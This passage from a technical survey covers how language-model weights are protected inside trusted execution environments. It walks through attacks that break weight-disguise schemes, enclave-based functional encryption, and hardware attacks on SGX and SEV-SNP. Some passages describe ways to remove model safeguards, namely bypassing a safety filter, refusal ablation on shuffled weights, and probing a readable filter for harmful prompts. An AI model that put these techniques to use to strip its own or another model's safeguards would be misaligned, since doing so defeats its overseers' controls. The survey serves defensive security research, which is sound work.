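ShadowNet's disguise barely helped, because the attacker recovered 95% of the disguised weights. Moving more of the model into the TEE helped only when little remained outside. To reduce theft to the black-box level, the first four systems in the table after "No protection" had to run between 82% and 95% of the computation in the TEE on average. The amount varied so much between models and datasets that an owner would have to test each combination.

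These tests used image classifiers, but Huang, Li and colleagues found in *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment* that securing only the output layer also fails to protect large language models.

### TEESlice

Zhang and colleagues blame the practice of training a model on private data before dividing it, because that training changes weights in every layer. Their alternative, TEESlice, divides the model before private training begins.

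The GPU runs a public model that was not trained on the private data. The owner adds private layers, called slices, that take the output of one public layer and feed into a later one. Each slice is about 18 times smaller than the layer it accompanies. During training, each slice gets an importance score. The owner repeatedly removes the least important slices and retrains the others, as long as accuracy stays within 1% of the original model's.

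The TEE runs the remaining slices and the activation functions. It sends masked inputs to the GPU and checks the answers as Slalom does. Slalom's inability to hide W doesn't matter here because the weights on the GPU are public.

TEESlice ran an average of 4.95% of the computation in the TEE, ranging from 0.34% to 12.48%. Its replacement for VGG16 processed 42 to 73 images per second, compared with 1.55 for the whole model in an enclave and 103 on an unprotected GPU. Accuracy mostly stayed close to the original, although ResNet18's fell from 79.9% to 76.8% on the 100-class photographs.

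TEESlice suits an owner whose private contribution is a small addition to a public model. A company that trained its whole model privately has no public part to put on the GPU. For language models, the natural slices are LoRA adapters trained on private data, but keeping all of them in the TEE requires a lot of slow communication. *AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore keeps only the most sensitive adapters in the TEE.

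### Attacks on disguised language-model weights

Shuffling and scaling fail because they don't change the direction of a neuron's weight vector. Suppose a public neuron has the weights (3, 4), and private fine-tuning changes them to (3.1, 4). The owner halves them to (1.55, 2) and moves them to another row. The weight vector still points in almost the same direction as (3, 4), so an attacker can find the neuron's original place by comparing it with every neuron in the public model.

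Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Game of Arrows*, measured how reliably a fine-tuned neuron can be matched to its public original by direction. On a scale where 0 means the same direction and 1 means a right angle, a fine-tuned neuron was typically 0.0006 from its public original and about 0.80 from the next closest neuron. Their attack, ArrowMatch, matches the neurons, rescales them to the lengths of their public originals and fine-tunes the result on a little data. Against five methods of disguising the weights, the stolen models were on average 1.67 times as accurate as models stolen with black-box access, compared with 1.70 times when the weights were completely unprotected.

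The same researchers proposed a defence called ArrowCloak, which replaces each neuron's weights w with p·w + q·v and then shuffles the neurons. The numbers p and q differ for every neuron, but the secret list v is the same throughout a table of weights. Adding q·v changes the direction of each neuron's weights, and the TEE can remove its effect with little computation because it computes v·x only once for each input x. Against ArrowCloak, ArrowMatch did only about 10% better than black-box access. Wang and colleagues also argued that undoing the disguise was as hard as learning with errors, the lattice problem behind several functional encryption schemes.

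Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) broke ArrowCloak in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*. The direction v stands out when the attacker analyses the whole table, because every neuron contains a multiple of it. The attacker estimates v with a standard matrix decomposition, removes everything along it from both the public and the disguised weights, and matches what is left. A least-squares fit then gives p and q for each neuron. The attack recovered between 99.92% and 100% of the hidden order without any queries. The reconstructed classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94% to 99.5% of test inputs.

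The security argument was wrong as well. Wang and colleagues had rewritten ArrowCloak's equation to look like learning with errors, but a security proof needed to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve learning with errors. Learning with errors is also believed to be hard only when the tables are random and the errors are independent, while ArrowCloak's tables and errors all depend on the same private weights.

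Using many secret directions instead of one weakens the attack. With 512 directions, the stolen version of BERT, a small language model, agreed with the original on only 48% of inputs in a test with two possible answers, which is no better than guessing. But removing 512 directions from a 768-by-768 table takes about 786,000 multiplications per input, more than the 590,000 the TEE would need to compute the layer itself without the GPU.

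Zhou and colleagues went on to attack all four operations at once. Owners often change the disguise every few queries so that attackers can't collect observations of the same one. This gives the attacker several views of the same weights, and the attack, Collapse, uses them to remove low-rank masks:

1. The attacker works out which neurons correspond in four differently disguised views.
2. From two views, it takes a small group of neurons and finds all the directions that their weights span. It does the same with a second group. The only directions the two groups share are those of the masks.
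3. It repeats this with the other two views. Combining the results reveals each neuron's weights without the mask.
4. It uses the public model to restore the original order and approximate lengths, and fine-tunes the result.

Collapse worked against every disguise tested, on models with up to 1.5 billion weights. The stolen models averaged about 90% accuracy, compared with 91.1% for unprotected weights and 62.5% for black-box access. One of the broken systems was the year-old *LoRO*, which relies on low-rank masks. Xiong and colleagues (2025) had presented it as a secure way to run language models with a slowdown of 1.49 times, compared with 112 times when the whole model runs in a TEE.

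Zhou and colleagues also propose a stronger disguise that mixes the weights of different neurons. It reduced the average accuracy of stolen models to 62.2%, about the black-box level. They tested it only against the existing version of Collapse, and ArrowCloak had looked just as good against the attack it was designed to stop. They don't claim that the new disguise is secure in general.

The new disguise is also slow. In the prototype, one of BERT's 12 blocks took 903 milliseconds. The GPU's computation took only 5 of those, and most of the rest was spent moving data and removing the disguise.

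### Reusing masks

All the attacks described so far depend on a public model that resembles the private one. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) presents an attack that doesn't need one. It targets systems like TransLinkGuard, which shuffles the weights and has the TEE rearrange the data within every layer. Before rearranging the data, the TEE adds a random mask m so that an observer can't work out the secret order.

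The TEE needs the effect of the mask m on the layer's output, and computing it for every query is too slow. Implementations therefore prepare a small set of masks and their effects, then combine them with new random factors for each query. Each combined mask looks random, but it always lies in the space spanned by the same few prepared masks. An attacker who watches enough queries can identify that space and recover the secret order, and with it the weights. The attack took about six minutes for one layer of the 8-billion-weight version of Llama-3. Saini and colleagues showed that it scales to a model with 405 billion weights.

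Using each mask only once, as Slalom does, would prevent this attack, but the TEE would have to prepare a new mask for every layer and every token.

### Fewer trips to the TEE

Wang, Guan and colleagues write in *SLIM* that disguises are generally either slow but backed by security guarantees, because the GPU has to exchange data with the TEE so often, or fast but insecure. *Amulet* is one of two systems from 2025 that try to reduce the number of exchanges. Its TEE decrypts the weights after key release, disguises them and places the disguised version in ordinary memory. The TEE then exchanges data with the GPU only twice for each run of the model.

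Mohanty, Kang and colleagues (2025) designed *DistilLock* for customers who want to distil a private model into a smaller one without sending their data to the owner. The owner shuffles the order of the internal values throughout the private model. The TEE converts each input token into a list of numbers in the shuffled order, which takes only 0.44% to 1.11% of the computation, and the GPU does the rest. If the input isn't in the shuffled order, the private model returns random answers and can't be used to train the smaller one.

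In Mohanty and colleagues' tests, attackers who tried to steal the model reached 0.98 times the accuracy of black-box access, but they simply started training from the shuffled weights. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the same attack on TransLinkGuard's shuffled weights averaged 41% accuracy, while the Collapse attack reached 90.6%. Mohanty and colleagues also argue that there are too many possible orders for anyone to guess the right one, but an attacker with a similar public model can match the values one at a time.

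In DistilLock's equations, the numbers for each token leave the TEE without a mask, and the same token always produces the same numbers. A customer could submit text that contains every token once and record the results in a table, which would have about 128,000 entries for Llama-3. The customer could then use the table in place of the TEE and run the shuffled model indefinitely, without permission and without learning the original order. DistilLock is supposed to delete the private model after distillation, but a customer who controls the device can keep a copy.

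### What an attacker can change in the exposed part

Whoever controls the device can write to the GPU's memory as well as read it. Attestation covers only the software in the TEE, so the TEE itself has to detect changes to the GPU's memory.

In Freivalds' check, the TEE computes t from the genuine weights W, so if someone alters W on the GPU, the answers almost always fail the check and the TEE can refuse to continue. In TEESlice, the check protects the public part of the model from changes, while the TEE protects the private slices.

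Soter and another system, TSQP, use a weaker check, in which the TEE mixes the real data with test inputs whose answers it already knows. To save time, Soter prepares only ten test inputs and makes new ones by combining them. Saini and colleagues showed that an attacker can compare several batches, find the directions that the test inputs share, and so recognise every test input. The attacker can then answer the tests correctly and change any other result, for example to bypass a safety filter. Freivalds' check avoids this weakness because s never leaves the TEE.

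Many studies of disguised weights do not cover tampering. Wang et al., Liu et al. and Zhou et al. all assume a device owner who tries to steal the model but otherwise follows the rules. They also assume that the TEE is secure, although a malicious host may be able to steal weights by watching the TEE's encrypted memory.

Without a reliable check, disguising the weights may not prevent an attacker from removing safeguards. In DistilLock, the GPU handles the model's internal values in a shuffled but consistent order. An attacker could therefore find the refusal direction in shuffled form and use it to perform refusal ablation on the shuffled weights. The attacker could also fine-tune the exposed layers without unshuffling them, since training works equally well whatever order the values are in.

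## Functional encryption built from enclaves

Cryptographic functional encryption takes hours to run even a tiny neural network. An enclave can restrict access to data in the same way with far less computation, by decrypting the data, running a function that the owner has approved, and returning only the result. *Iron* (Fisch, Vinayagamurthy et al., 2017) uses this approach to build a complete functional encryption scheme on Intel SGX, with a prototype and a security proof.

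### How Iron works

Iron uses a key manager enclave on the owner's machine, and a decryption enclave and one or more function enclaves on the customer's:

1. **Setup.** The key manager creates one pair of keys for encryption and another for signatures. It publishes the public key of each pair and stores the secret ones in a form that only the same enclave on the same chip can decrypt. The master secret key is in effect the ability to make this enclave sign.
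2. **Preparing a customer's machine.** The decryption enclave sends the key manager an attestation report, which shows that it runs the expected code and holds the owner's genuine public key for checking signatures. The key manager then sends it the decryption key over an encrypted connection. Each machine needs this step only once.
3. **Issuing a function key.** The owner wraps the function f in a program, the function enclave, and works out its measurement. The key manager signs the measurement, and this signature is the function key.
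4. **Encryption.** Anyone can encrypt data with the public key, using ordinary software and no enclave.
5. **Decryption.** The customer starts the function enclave and gives it a ciphertext and the signature. The function enclave proves its measurement to the decryption enclave by local attestation, which relies on a secret that only enclaves on the same chip can use. If the owner's signature matches the measurement, the decryption enclave passes on the decryption key. The function enclave decrypts the message m and returns f(m).

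The customer's untrusted software starts the function enclave, but this does no harm because altering the program would change its measurement. Fisch and colleagues used a separate enclave for each function because SGX at the time couldn't load new code into a running enclave. The alternative, interpreting the function line by line in the decryption enclave, was about ten times as fast for a very simple function because it avoided creating another enclave, but it would slow down complex functions.

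Iron resembles the key release described earlier, with the function enclave acting as the loader. The main difference is that the owner doesn't need to take part once the machine is ready and the customer has the function key. The owner can also sign new functions later for data that customers already hold.

### How fast it runs

Setup took 141 milliseconds on a desktop processor, and signing a function took 11. Fisch and colleagues compared their system's decryption with that of cryptographic schemes for three simple functions. The first, identity-based encryption, returns a message only to the person it is addressed to. The second, order-revealing encryption, shows which of two encrypted numbers is larger. The third evaluates a short logical formula on three encrypted 16-bit strings.

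| Function | Iron, one decryption | Iron, average over 1,000 | Cryptographic scheme | Ciphertext size, Iron and cryptographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity-based encryption | 17.8 ms | 0.39 ms | 49 ms | 175 and 471 bytes |
| Order-revealing encryption | 23.8 ms | 0.32 ms | 4 minutes | 172 bytes and 4.7 GB |
| Logical formula | 22.8 ms | 0.45 ms | 3 minutes | 170 bytes and 2.5 GB |

Creating the function enclave takes most of the time for a single decryption, but the enclave can then process any number of ciphertexts. The slow schemes in the last two rows use multilinear maps, which extend pairings to products of more than two hidden values. Fisch and colleagues took those times from earlier work instead of measuring them on their own machine, but that can hardly explain an 8,000- to 10,000-fold difference.

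These results are of little use for predicting how fast a language model would run. The messages were at most 35 bits long, and early SGX enclaves had far too little memory for such a model. Fisch and colleagues also wrote the three functions so that their memory access patterns didn't depend on secret data, and warned that larger functions might need slower methods to achieve this. The confidential virtual machines and GPUs described earlier have enough memory for a language model, and their measured slowdowns are a better guide to how much an Iron-like system would slow down a model today.

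### Functions with memory and randomness

Language models usually choose each token at random from the likely ones, and an owner may want a function that counts queries. Standard functional encryption covers neither case. Bhatotia, Kohlweiss and colleagues, in *Steel* (2021), extended Iron to functions of the form

F(x, s, r) = (y, s′),

where x is the decrypted message, s is the function's saved state, r is fresh randomness, y is the output and s′ is the new state. To limit queries, s could be the number that remain. Earlier cryptographic schemes for randomised functions needed a new function key for each run, because the same key always gave the same output for a given ciphertext.

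In Steel, the function enclave stores the state between runs. Steel also drops Iron's separate signature keys. Instead, the key manager outputs the approved function, and the hardware's attestation signature on this output becomes the function key. Whoever encrypts a message must add a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that they know the message without revealing it.

Steel's security proof assumes ideal attested execution, in which nobody can read an enclave's memory or forge its attestation, and each run continues from the state the last one left. The proof also holds when other protocols use the same hardware at the same time. But Bhatotia and colleagues concede that no existing TEE meets this ideal, and show how Steel fails without it.

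Suppose the saved state is an allowance of 1,000 queries. In a rollback attack, the customer crashes the enclave and restarts it with an earlier encrypted state, just as they could restore an old copy of a query counter in an obfuscated program. In a forking attack, the customer runs two copies of the enclave side by side, each with its own allowance. Neither attack helps against Iron's functions, because they keep no state between runs.

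Bhatotia and colleagues suggest that the decryption enclave also store a counter for each function. It would release the decryption key only if the function enclave's counter had risen since the last request. Only the decryption enclave would then need full protection against rollback. SGX offered hardware counters for this purpose, but they were slow and wore out, and an attacker could wear them out deliberately. Alternatively, several machines can track the latest state together, which requires them to communicate.

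In *AGATE*, Martinico and Kohlweiss (2024) propose that designers state which features an enclave has, which attacks it allows and what its attestation covers. A proof can then start from a weaker, more realistic TEE and add a mechanism that removes a particular attack. They too find it unclear whether any real TEE can provide the security that proofs like Steel's assume.

### Two signed functions for one model

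An owner could apply Iron to a model with weights W as follows. It encrypts W once, using AES for the weights and the public key for the short AES key, and gives the file to the customer. It then signs two functions:

- **Answer(W, prompt)** checks the prompt with a safety filter, runs the model, checks the answer and returns it.
- **Hash(W)** returns a cryptographic hash of the weights.

The owner never signs a function that returns W or trains it. The customer's options are then as follows:

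| What the customer tries | Result |
|---|---|
| Submitting prompts | Works any number of times, without the owner's involvement |
| Checking the hash of the weights | Works |
| Removing the filter from Answer | The measurement changes, so the decryption enclave withholds the key |
| Fine-tuning W or removing its refusals by ablation | Needs a function that the owner hasn't signed |
| Editing the encrypted file | Decryption detects the change and fails |
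| Combining the two function keys | Gives only answers and the hash |
| Training an imitation on the answers | Works |

Iron is stricter than the inner-product scheme, in which a customer could add two function keys to make a third and could change encrypted weights without reading them. Iron's function keys are signatures on approved programs, and a customer can't combine two of them to make a signature on a new program. Its encryption method is also designed to withstand altered ciphertexts.

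A customer that serves the model to others could still substitute a cheaper one, as with the loader described earlier. Here, the customer would encrypt the cheaper model with the public key and run it in Answer. Iron can prevent this with a mode in which each input to a function has a numbered slot, and the function enclave rejects any ciphertext that doesn't contain the owner's signature for its slot. If the owner keeps the signature for the weights' slot secret, Answer accepts only weights that the owner encrypted.

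These may include an older version with weaker safeguards. A separate Hash function wouldn't reveal that the customer had switched to it, because the customer could run Hash on the new version and Answer on the old one. Answer should therefore return the hash along with each answer, over an encrypted connection that ends inside the attested enclave.

Steel's published design would undermine this evidence. Its function enclave has a "backdoor" that the security proof needs. If the caller supplies an output, the enclave returns that output with a genuine attestation signature. Bhatotia and colleagues consider this harmless because only the caller sees the result. Here, however, the caller could show someone else a false answer or hash with a valid signature. An owner who wanted outsiders to rely on these signatures would have to remove the backdoor and adapt the proof.

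Iron also leaves the code of each function readable. The customer could study the filter on its own computer and look for harmful prompts that get past it. If the filter is itself a neural network, the owner can encrypt its weights together with W, so only its general design stays visible.

This approach gives less control over use than a key service that the customer must contact at each start, because a signature stays valid indefinitely, as function keys do in cryptographic schemes. Fisch and colleagues suggest adding an expiry date for the enclave to check against a trusted clock. Limiting the number of queries would need a count shared by all the customer's machines and protected against rollback.

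### What a flawed function would cost

In cryptographic functional encryption, a key for a badly chosen function f reveals only f(m). A mistake in Iron can reveal much more because the function enclave receives the decryption key itself. Suppose Answer contains a bug that lets an attacker read beyond the end of a list in memory by sending a specially written prompt. The attacker might then read the decryption key as well as W. With that key, the attacker could decrypt every other model encrypted under the same public key, including later versions, on an ordinary computer and without any function keys.

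Correcting the program would not invalidate the old signature, so the customer could keep running the flawed version. The owner would have to create new keys for future models, but anyone who had kept the old files could still decrypt them with the stolen key.

An owner can limit the loss by using a different pair of keys for each model. The decryption enclave could also decrypt the weights itself and pass only those to the function enclave, so that a bug in Answer could still expose W but not the decryption key.

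A function can also leak the weights while working as written. Suppose the owner signs a function that returns the hash of any single weight, to help customers find damaged files. A two-byte weight has only 65,536 possible values, so a customer can hash them all, look up each hash the function returns in that list, and recover the whole model one weight at a time. A single hash of all the weights together doesn't allow this, because there are far too many combinations to try.

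Iron's security proof covers neither mistake, since it takes the signed functions as given. Fisch and colleagues describe an extension that requires several authorities to sign each function. This would let independent reviewers block a dangerous function if they noticed the problem.

### Mathematical and hardware assumptions

Cryptographic functional encryption fails if the mathematical problem behind it turns out to be easy to solve. That problem is well studied for inner products, but the lattice-based schemes for general functions depend on the newer assumptions discussed earlier. Hsieh and colleagues report that attacks have exposed structural weaknesses in several of these assumptions.

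Iron needs only standard encryption and signatures, but its security proof also assumes that the hardware leaks nothing. The simulator in the proof may fake the chip's replies, which lets Iron achieve a form of simulation security that is otherwise impossible. If a real chip leaks, the proof no longer applies. Fisch and colleagues wrote in 2017 that nobody had yet demonstrated a successful physical attack on SGX, but such attacks have since been demonstrated.

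| | Cryptographic functional encryption | Iron |
|---|---|---|
| What must hold | A mathematical problem stays hard | Standard cryptography holds, and every enclave with the decryption key keeps it secret |
| What an attacker needs | A better algorithm and a copy of the ciphertext | A leak from one enclave, or a forged attestation, and a copy of the ciphertext |
| What a failure exposes | Potentially everything that anyone has encrypted with the scheme | Everything encrypted under one owner's public key |
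| Cost for general functions | Far from practical | Milliseconds for the small functions tested |

In Iron, if any one enclave leaks the decryption key, every ciphertext under the matching public key is exposed, so the risk grows with the number of machines. If each machine had a 0.1% chance of leaking the key in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak among 1,000 machines would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. An attacker who can forge an attestation can get the key without breaking into any of the machines, because the key manager will send it to a fake enclave.

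Fisch and colleagues also designed a version that limits the damage from a leak. Each message has its own key, which the customer's enclave must request from the key manager for every decryption. The key manager never releases the main decryption key, so an enclave that leaks exposes only the messages it has handled. The proof for this version doesn't need to fake the chip's replies, but it still assumes that enclaves don't leak. The key manager's work doesn't grow with the size of the message or the function, but it has to be online for every decryption. For a model that stays in the enclave's memory between prompts, one request at each start would be enough, as in the key release described earlier.

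## Attacks by whoever controls the host software

Key release and Iron both assume that a TEE keeps its secrets from the host and that attestation reports are true. Researchers have broken both assumptions using only software on the host. The attacker usually has to control the hypervisor, as a cloud administrator or a customer with its own server does. Some attacks also require control of the UEFI, the start-up firmware often still called the BIOS.

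The data key that decrypts the stored weights is typically 16 or 32 bytes long, so an attack that leaks a few bytes at the right moment can expose the whole model.

### Leaks through shared parts of the processor

A TEE and other programs share the processor's caches, which are small, fast memories for recently used data. To save time, a processor often starts working with data before it finishes checking whether a program may access it. If the check fails, the processor discards the result. But the discarded work still changes what is in the cache, and an attacker can detect the change by timing later reads.

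Foreshadow, a 2018 attack, used this effect to read data from SGX enclaves, including keys that signed attestation reports. Anyone with such a key could sign a report for a program that wasn't running. Intel responded with new microcode, the updatable low-level instructions inside a processor.

SKYFALL, which became public in November 2026, exploits a similar weakness in AMD's processors. Their caches predict the location of data from a micro-tag, a short hash of its address. Two addresses can share a micro-tag, so a program that reads its own memory can work with someone else's data until the processor compares the full addresses. A group of flaws disclosed in July 2025 already relied on shared micro-tags for the addresses that ordinary programs use. *SKYFALL* shows that the processor also computes micro-tags from physical addresses and from addresses used only inside the chip, and that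 AMD's earlier fixes left gaps.

A malicious hypervisor can exploit those gaps by making a protected virtual machine fail to start. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the processor has by then cached part of the machine's saved state, and it skips the usual clean-up. Researchers from ETH Zurich and Google recovered the contents of the machine's registers, which hold the values a processor is working on. In one test they recovered a disk-encryption key, after changing the machine's kernel to pause while the key was in the registers. A real attacker would have to stop the machine at that moment from outside, which the existing SEV-Step technique makes possible. AMD lists microcode dated 12 August 2026 and planned to give server makers the matching platform firmware in November.

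A loader that decrypts weights also has to put its key in registers, so SKYFALL directly threatens key release. The owner can shorten the exposure by having the loader erase the key once the weights are in memory.

TDXRay, also from 2026, observes which parts of memory a protected machine uses, without reading any data. Researchers at the University of California San Diego, CISPA (a German security institute) and Google claim that a malicious host can infer sensitive data from confidential virtual machines in this way, according to Intel's *TDXRay* (2026). AMD's *TDXRay* (2026) reports that they combined four methods of tracing memory accesses on Intel TDX, some precise enough to identify a single cache line. Intel and AMD both tell programmers to write code whose memory accesses don't depend on secrets, and neither treats the attack as exposing a processor flaw to repair.

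For a language model, this kind of tracing threatens the users' prompts more than the weights. The program looks up each token in a table, so the location it reads can reveal the token. When it multiplies by a matrix of weights, it normally reads every weight in the same order regardless of the values, so the trace reveals little beyond the matrix's size.

*Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) shows that software with control of the operating system can recover weights and biases from an SGX enclave by watching the memory accesses of activation functions. Some implementations run different code for different ranges of input, so an observer who sees which code runs learns which range the neuron's weighted sum falls in.

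Suppose a neuron with one input computes wx + b, and its activation function is known to switch to different code when this sum reaches 0 and again when it reaches 6. If an attacker who can choose x sees the first switch at x = 2 and the second at x = 4, then 2w + b = 0 and 4w + b = 6, so w = 3 and b = −6. The paper reports that such input-dependent functions are widely used in popular machine-learning software. Developers can remove this leak by rewriting the functions to access memory the same way for every input, as cryptographic libraries already do.

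AMD has taken the same position on two further leaks in SEV-SNP. One uses features that divide the cache and memory bandwidth between virtual machines, and AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* places it outside the threat model. The other, GhostFetch, uses the circuits that load data before a program needs it. AMD's *Prefetcher Side Channel Attack* notes that it works only if the program's branches or memory accesses depend on a secret. An owner can't wait for a patch against such leaks, so the code that handles the key and the weights has to avoid them from the start.

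### Neural network weights from repeated ciphertexts

*HyperTheft* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) described an attack designed specifically to steal neural networks from TEEs. It exploited the deterministic memory encryption of AMD's SEV family. The hypervisor could read the encrypted memory, so if a program wrote to an address twice and the ciphertext didn't change, an attacker controlling the hypervisor knew that both values were equal.

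Neural networks write to the same memory addresses repeatedly. Suppose a program computes a neuron's weighted sum in one memory slot, overwriting the previous total at each step. With weights (2, 0, 3) and input (1, 1, 1), the totals are 2, 2 and 5. The ciphertext stays the same after the second step, which reveals that the second product was zero.

Such coincidences don't reveal every weight, and a few wrong weights can make a network useless. Yuan and colleagues therefore trained a hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs weights for another network, rather than trying to recover the exact values. The hypernetwork takes a record of the repeated ciphertexts from the victim's run and produces weights for a substitute network that performs the same task.

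The attacker must know what kind of input the victim takes, such as chest X-rays, and whether it sorts inputs into classes or predicts a number. The attacker doesn't need the network's structure, its training data or the ability to send it queries. One run is enough if the victim answers a yes-or-no question or predicts a number. If the victim sorts inputs into an unknown number of classes, the attack builds a separate yes-or-no stand-in for each class and needs at least as many runs as there are classes.

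Yuan and colleagues generated more than 8,000 sets of weights this way. The attacked networks included ResNets and transformers, and ran in several versions of the PyTorch software or as compiled programs. The datasets included ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs) and chest X-rays. The stolen weights reached 77% to 97% accuracy on test data. The lower end of that range is less impressive for yes-or-no questions, since guessing is right half the time when both answers are equally common.

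The stolen weights also made two other attacks easier. In one, the attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data. In the other, the attacker finds the weights that matter most and flips some of their bits in the victim's memory, which makes the network give wrong answers to nearly every input. The attacker could do this without ever having seen the original weights.

HyperTheft is a much smaller threat to large language models. A stand-in that sorts X-rays is useful by itself. A language model, however, chooses among all the tokens in its vocabulary, about 128,000 for Llama-3, and one stand-in per token is hardly practical. The attack also depends on intermediate results that the processor writes to its main memory, but a model that runs on a protected GPU keeps most of them in the GPU's memory.

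Newer AMD chips have an optional feature, ciphertext hiding, that stops the hypervisor from reading a protected machine's encrypted memory. HyperTheft needs those ciphertexts, so the feature should stop the software-only version of the attack if the machine's operator has switched it on. Intel's TDX already prevents the hypervisor from reading the ciphertexts. But neither measure changes the encryption itself, and Yuan and colleagues point out that someone with hardware on the memory connection could still collect the ciphertexts from any TEE that encrypts deterministically.

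### Changing what an approved program does

Other attacks make an approved program malfunction in a way that helps the attacker. They don't read the protected memory, and the program's measurement stays the same.

A processor normally keeps recent changes in its cache and copies them to main memory later. CacheWarp, a 2023 attack, let a malicious hypervisor discard the cached changes, so the protected machine continued with old data. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde) describes this as reverting the machine's state. Suppose a program sets a variable to 0 for "no error", checks a password, and changes the variable to 1 if the password is wrong. If the hypervisor discards that last change, the program reads 0 and lets the attacker in. The flaw affected AMD's first three generations of EPYC server processors. AMD released a microcode update for the third, which was the first to offer SEV-SNP.

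StackWarp has a similar effect through the stack, an area of memory where a program keeps temporary values and the addresses it should return to after each subroutine. The stack pointer marks the program's current position in this area, and AMD's processors have a circuit, the stack engine, that speeds up changes to the pointer. Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (2026) discovered in *StackWarp* that the hypervisor can move a protected machine's stack pointer by interfering with the stack engine. The program then reads the wrong values or continues from the wrong place in its code.

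The attacker must control the hypervisor and run code on the same processor core as the victim. This is possible when simultaneous multithreading, which lets one core run two programs at once, is on. According to The Hacker News (2026), the researchers recovered an RSA-2048 private key, a common type of key for signatures and secure connections, from a single faulty signature. They also got past the password check of OpenSSH, the standard program for remote logins. CISPA reports a successful attack on sudo, which gives users administrator rights on Linux.

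CISPA lists all five generations of AMD's Zen processors as affected. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* lists the first two generations of EPYC servers, which don't offer SEV-SNP, as unaffected and gives fixes for the others. AMD rated the flaw 3.2 out of 10 under an older version of the standard severity scale and 4.6 under the current one. In both scores, AMD rated the loss of secrecy as none, although the researchers extracted a private key. An owner who relied on the scores alone could underestimate the danger to a data key.

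An owner can also avoid StackWarp without a patch. The attestation report shows whether the protected machine allows simultaneous multithreading, so a key service can withhold keys from machines that allow it. Disabling simultaneous multithreading slows some programs on the processor.

### How Fabricked corrupts the protection itself

The most damaging attacks on SEV-SNP happen before its protections are active or at a layer below them. They exploit AMD's Infinity Fabric, the on-chip network that connects the processor cores, memory, attached devices and the Secure Processor, which sets up SEV-SNP and signs attestation reports.

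For every address, the fabric has to decide whether a request should go to main memory or to a device such as a network card. It follows routing rules, and the UEFI sets the rules for devices when the server starts. Schlüter and colleagues found that an attacker who controls the UEFI and the hypervisor could use these rules to make the Secure Processor's own writes disappear. The attack, Fabricked, works as follows:

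1. The UEFI should lock the routing rules before the operating system starts. A malicious version leaves them unlocked.
2. When the host switches SEV-SNP on, the Secure Processor fills in the ownership table, which records who may write to each page of memory. The table is itself stored in main memory, and some of its entries protect the table.
3. Just before this happens, the hypervisor adds a rule that assigns the table's addresses to a device. The fabric applies device rules to the Secure Processor's requests first, so the writes never reach the memory.
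4. The Secure Processor notices nothing and reports that SEV-SNP is ready. The table still contains what the hypervisor put there, including entries that let the hypervisor change the table.
5. The hypervisor removes the false rule. Protected machines now start normally, but the hypervisor can give itself permission to write to any page.

Memory encryption still hides the contents of those pages. To get around it, the attacker uses SEV-SNP's debug mode, in which the Secure Processor decrypts or changes a protected machine's memory at the hypervisor's request. One bit in each machine's control page determines whether debug mode is on. The control page is encrypted too, but it has no checksum, and only the ownership table stops the hypervisor from writing to it.

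The attacker can switch the bit on without knowing which ciphertext would do it. Changing any part of an encrypted 16-byte block makes the whole block decrypt to effectively random data, so the debug bit comes out as 1 half the time. The hypervisor can try different ciphertexts until one works, which should take two attempts on average. In 1,006 experiments, Schlüter and colleagues needed an average of 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds, and never more than 21 attempts. From then on, the hypervisor could read and write all the machine's memory. The machine had already passed attestation with debug mode off and could not detect the change.

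The control page also contains the machine's measurement, which the Secure Processor copies into attestation reports. To forge a report, the attacker starts an approved machine and saves its encrypted measurement, then starts a malicious machine with its control page at the same address and replaces its encrypted measurement with the saved one. The encryption key for control pages stays the same until the server restarts, and the encryption is deterministic, so the saved copy decrypts to the approved measurement. In every attempt, the Secure Processor then signed a report describing the approved machine instead of the malicious one.

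The signature on such a report is genuine, and the chip's certificate is valid. A key service that compared the measurement with its policy would therefore send the data key to a malicious loader, which could write the weights to disk. The attacker wouldn't need to find a flaw in the approved loader or run it for long.

Schlüter and colleagues identified two causes. The Secure Processor didn't check that the UEFI had locked the routing rules, and the fabric gave device rules priority even when the Secure Processor had requested main memory. They couldn't determine whether the second cause was a hardware fault or a design decision. They tested only a fifth-generation EPYC processor, but AMD also released fixes for the third and fourth generations. The fixes reached server makers between 26 November and 15 December 2025, about four months after the researchers reported the flaw.

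Many motherboards accept only UEFI firmware signed by their manufacturer, which could stop an outside thief who has taken over the hypervisor from also taking over the UEFI. This requirement doesn't stop a cloud company that designs its own motherboards, or a customer who buys one that accepts modified firmware, as the researchers did.

### Three more attacks on the Secure Processor

*Fabricked* was the first of a family of interconnect corruption attacks. *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* traces the problem to the Infinity Fabric's original design. AMD built it for servers whose BIOS and hypervisor are trusted, so both could configure it freely. SEV-SNP treats both as hostile but left them much of that freedom, and the Secure Processor still relied on its reads and writes reaching their intended destinations.

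The attack in Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde's *BREAKFAST* requires control of the hypervisor but not of the UEFI. The chip contains internal components with their own control settings, and the hypervisor can change the addresses at which these components respond. The attacker uses the hypervisor to place a component's address over memory that the Secure Processor is about to write to, so the write changes the component's settings instead. The hypervisor isn't allowed to change those settings itself, but the Secure Processor has the highest privileges on the chip. This is a confused deputy attack, in which an attacker tricks a program into using its authority on the attacker's behalf.

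Giersfeld and colleagues used this to switch off the check that keeps devices out of protected memory. An ordinary graphics card could then overwrite the control page of a protected machine. Across 100,000 trials of each task, switching on debug mode took an average of 3.2 milliseconds and replacing a measurement took 1.1. Both tasks succeeded every time, on fourth- and fifth-generation chips. AMD (2026) rates the severity of the more serious of the two underlying flaws at 8.5 out of 10 and warns that it might also let an attacker run code on the Secure Processor.

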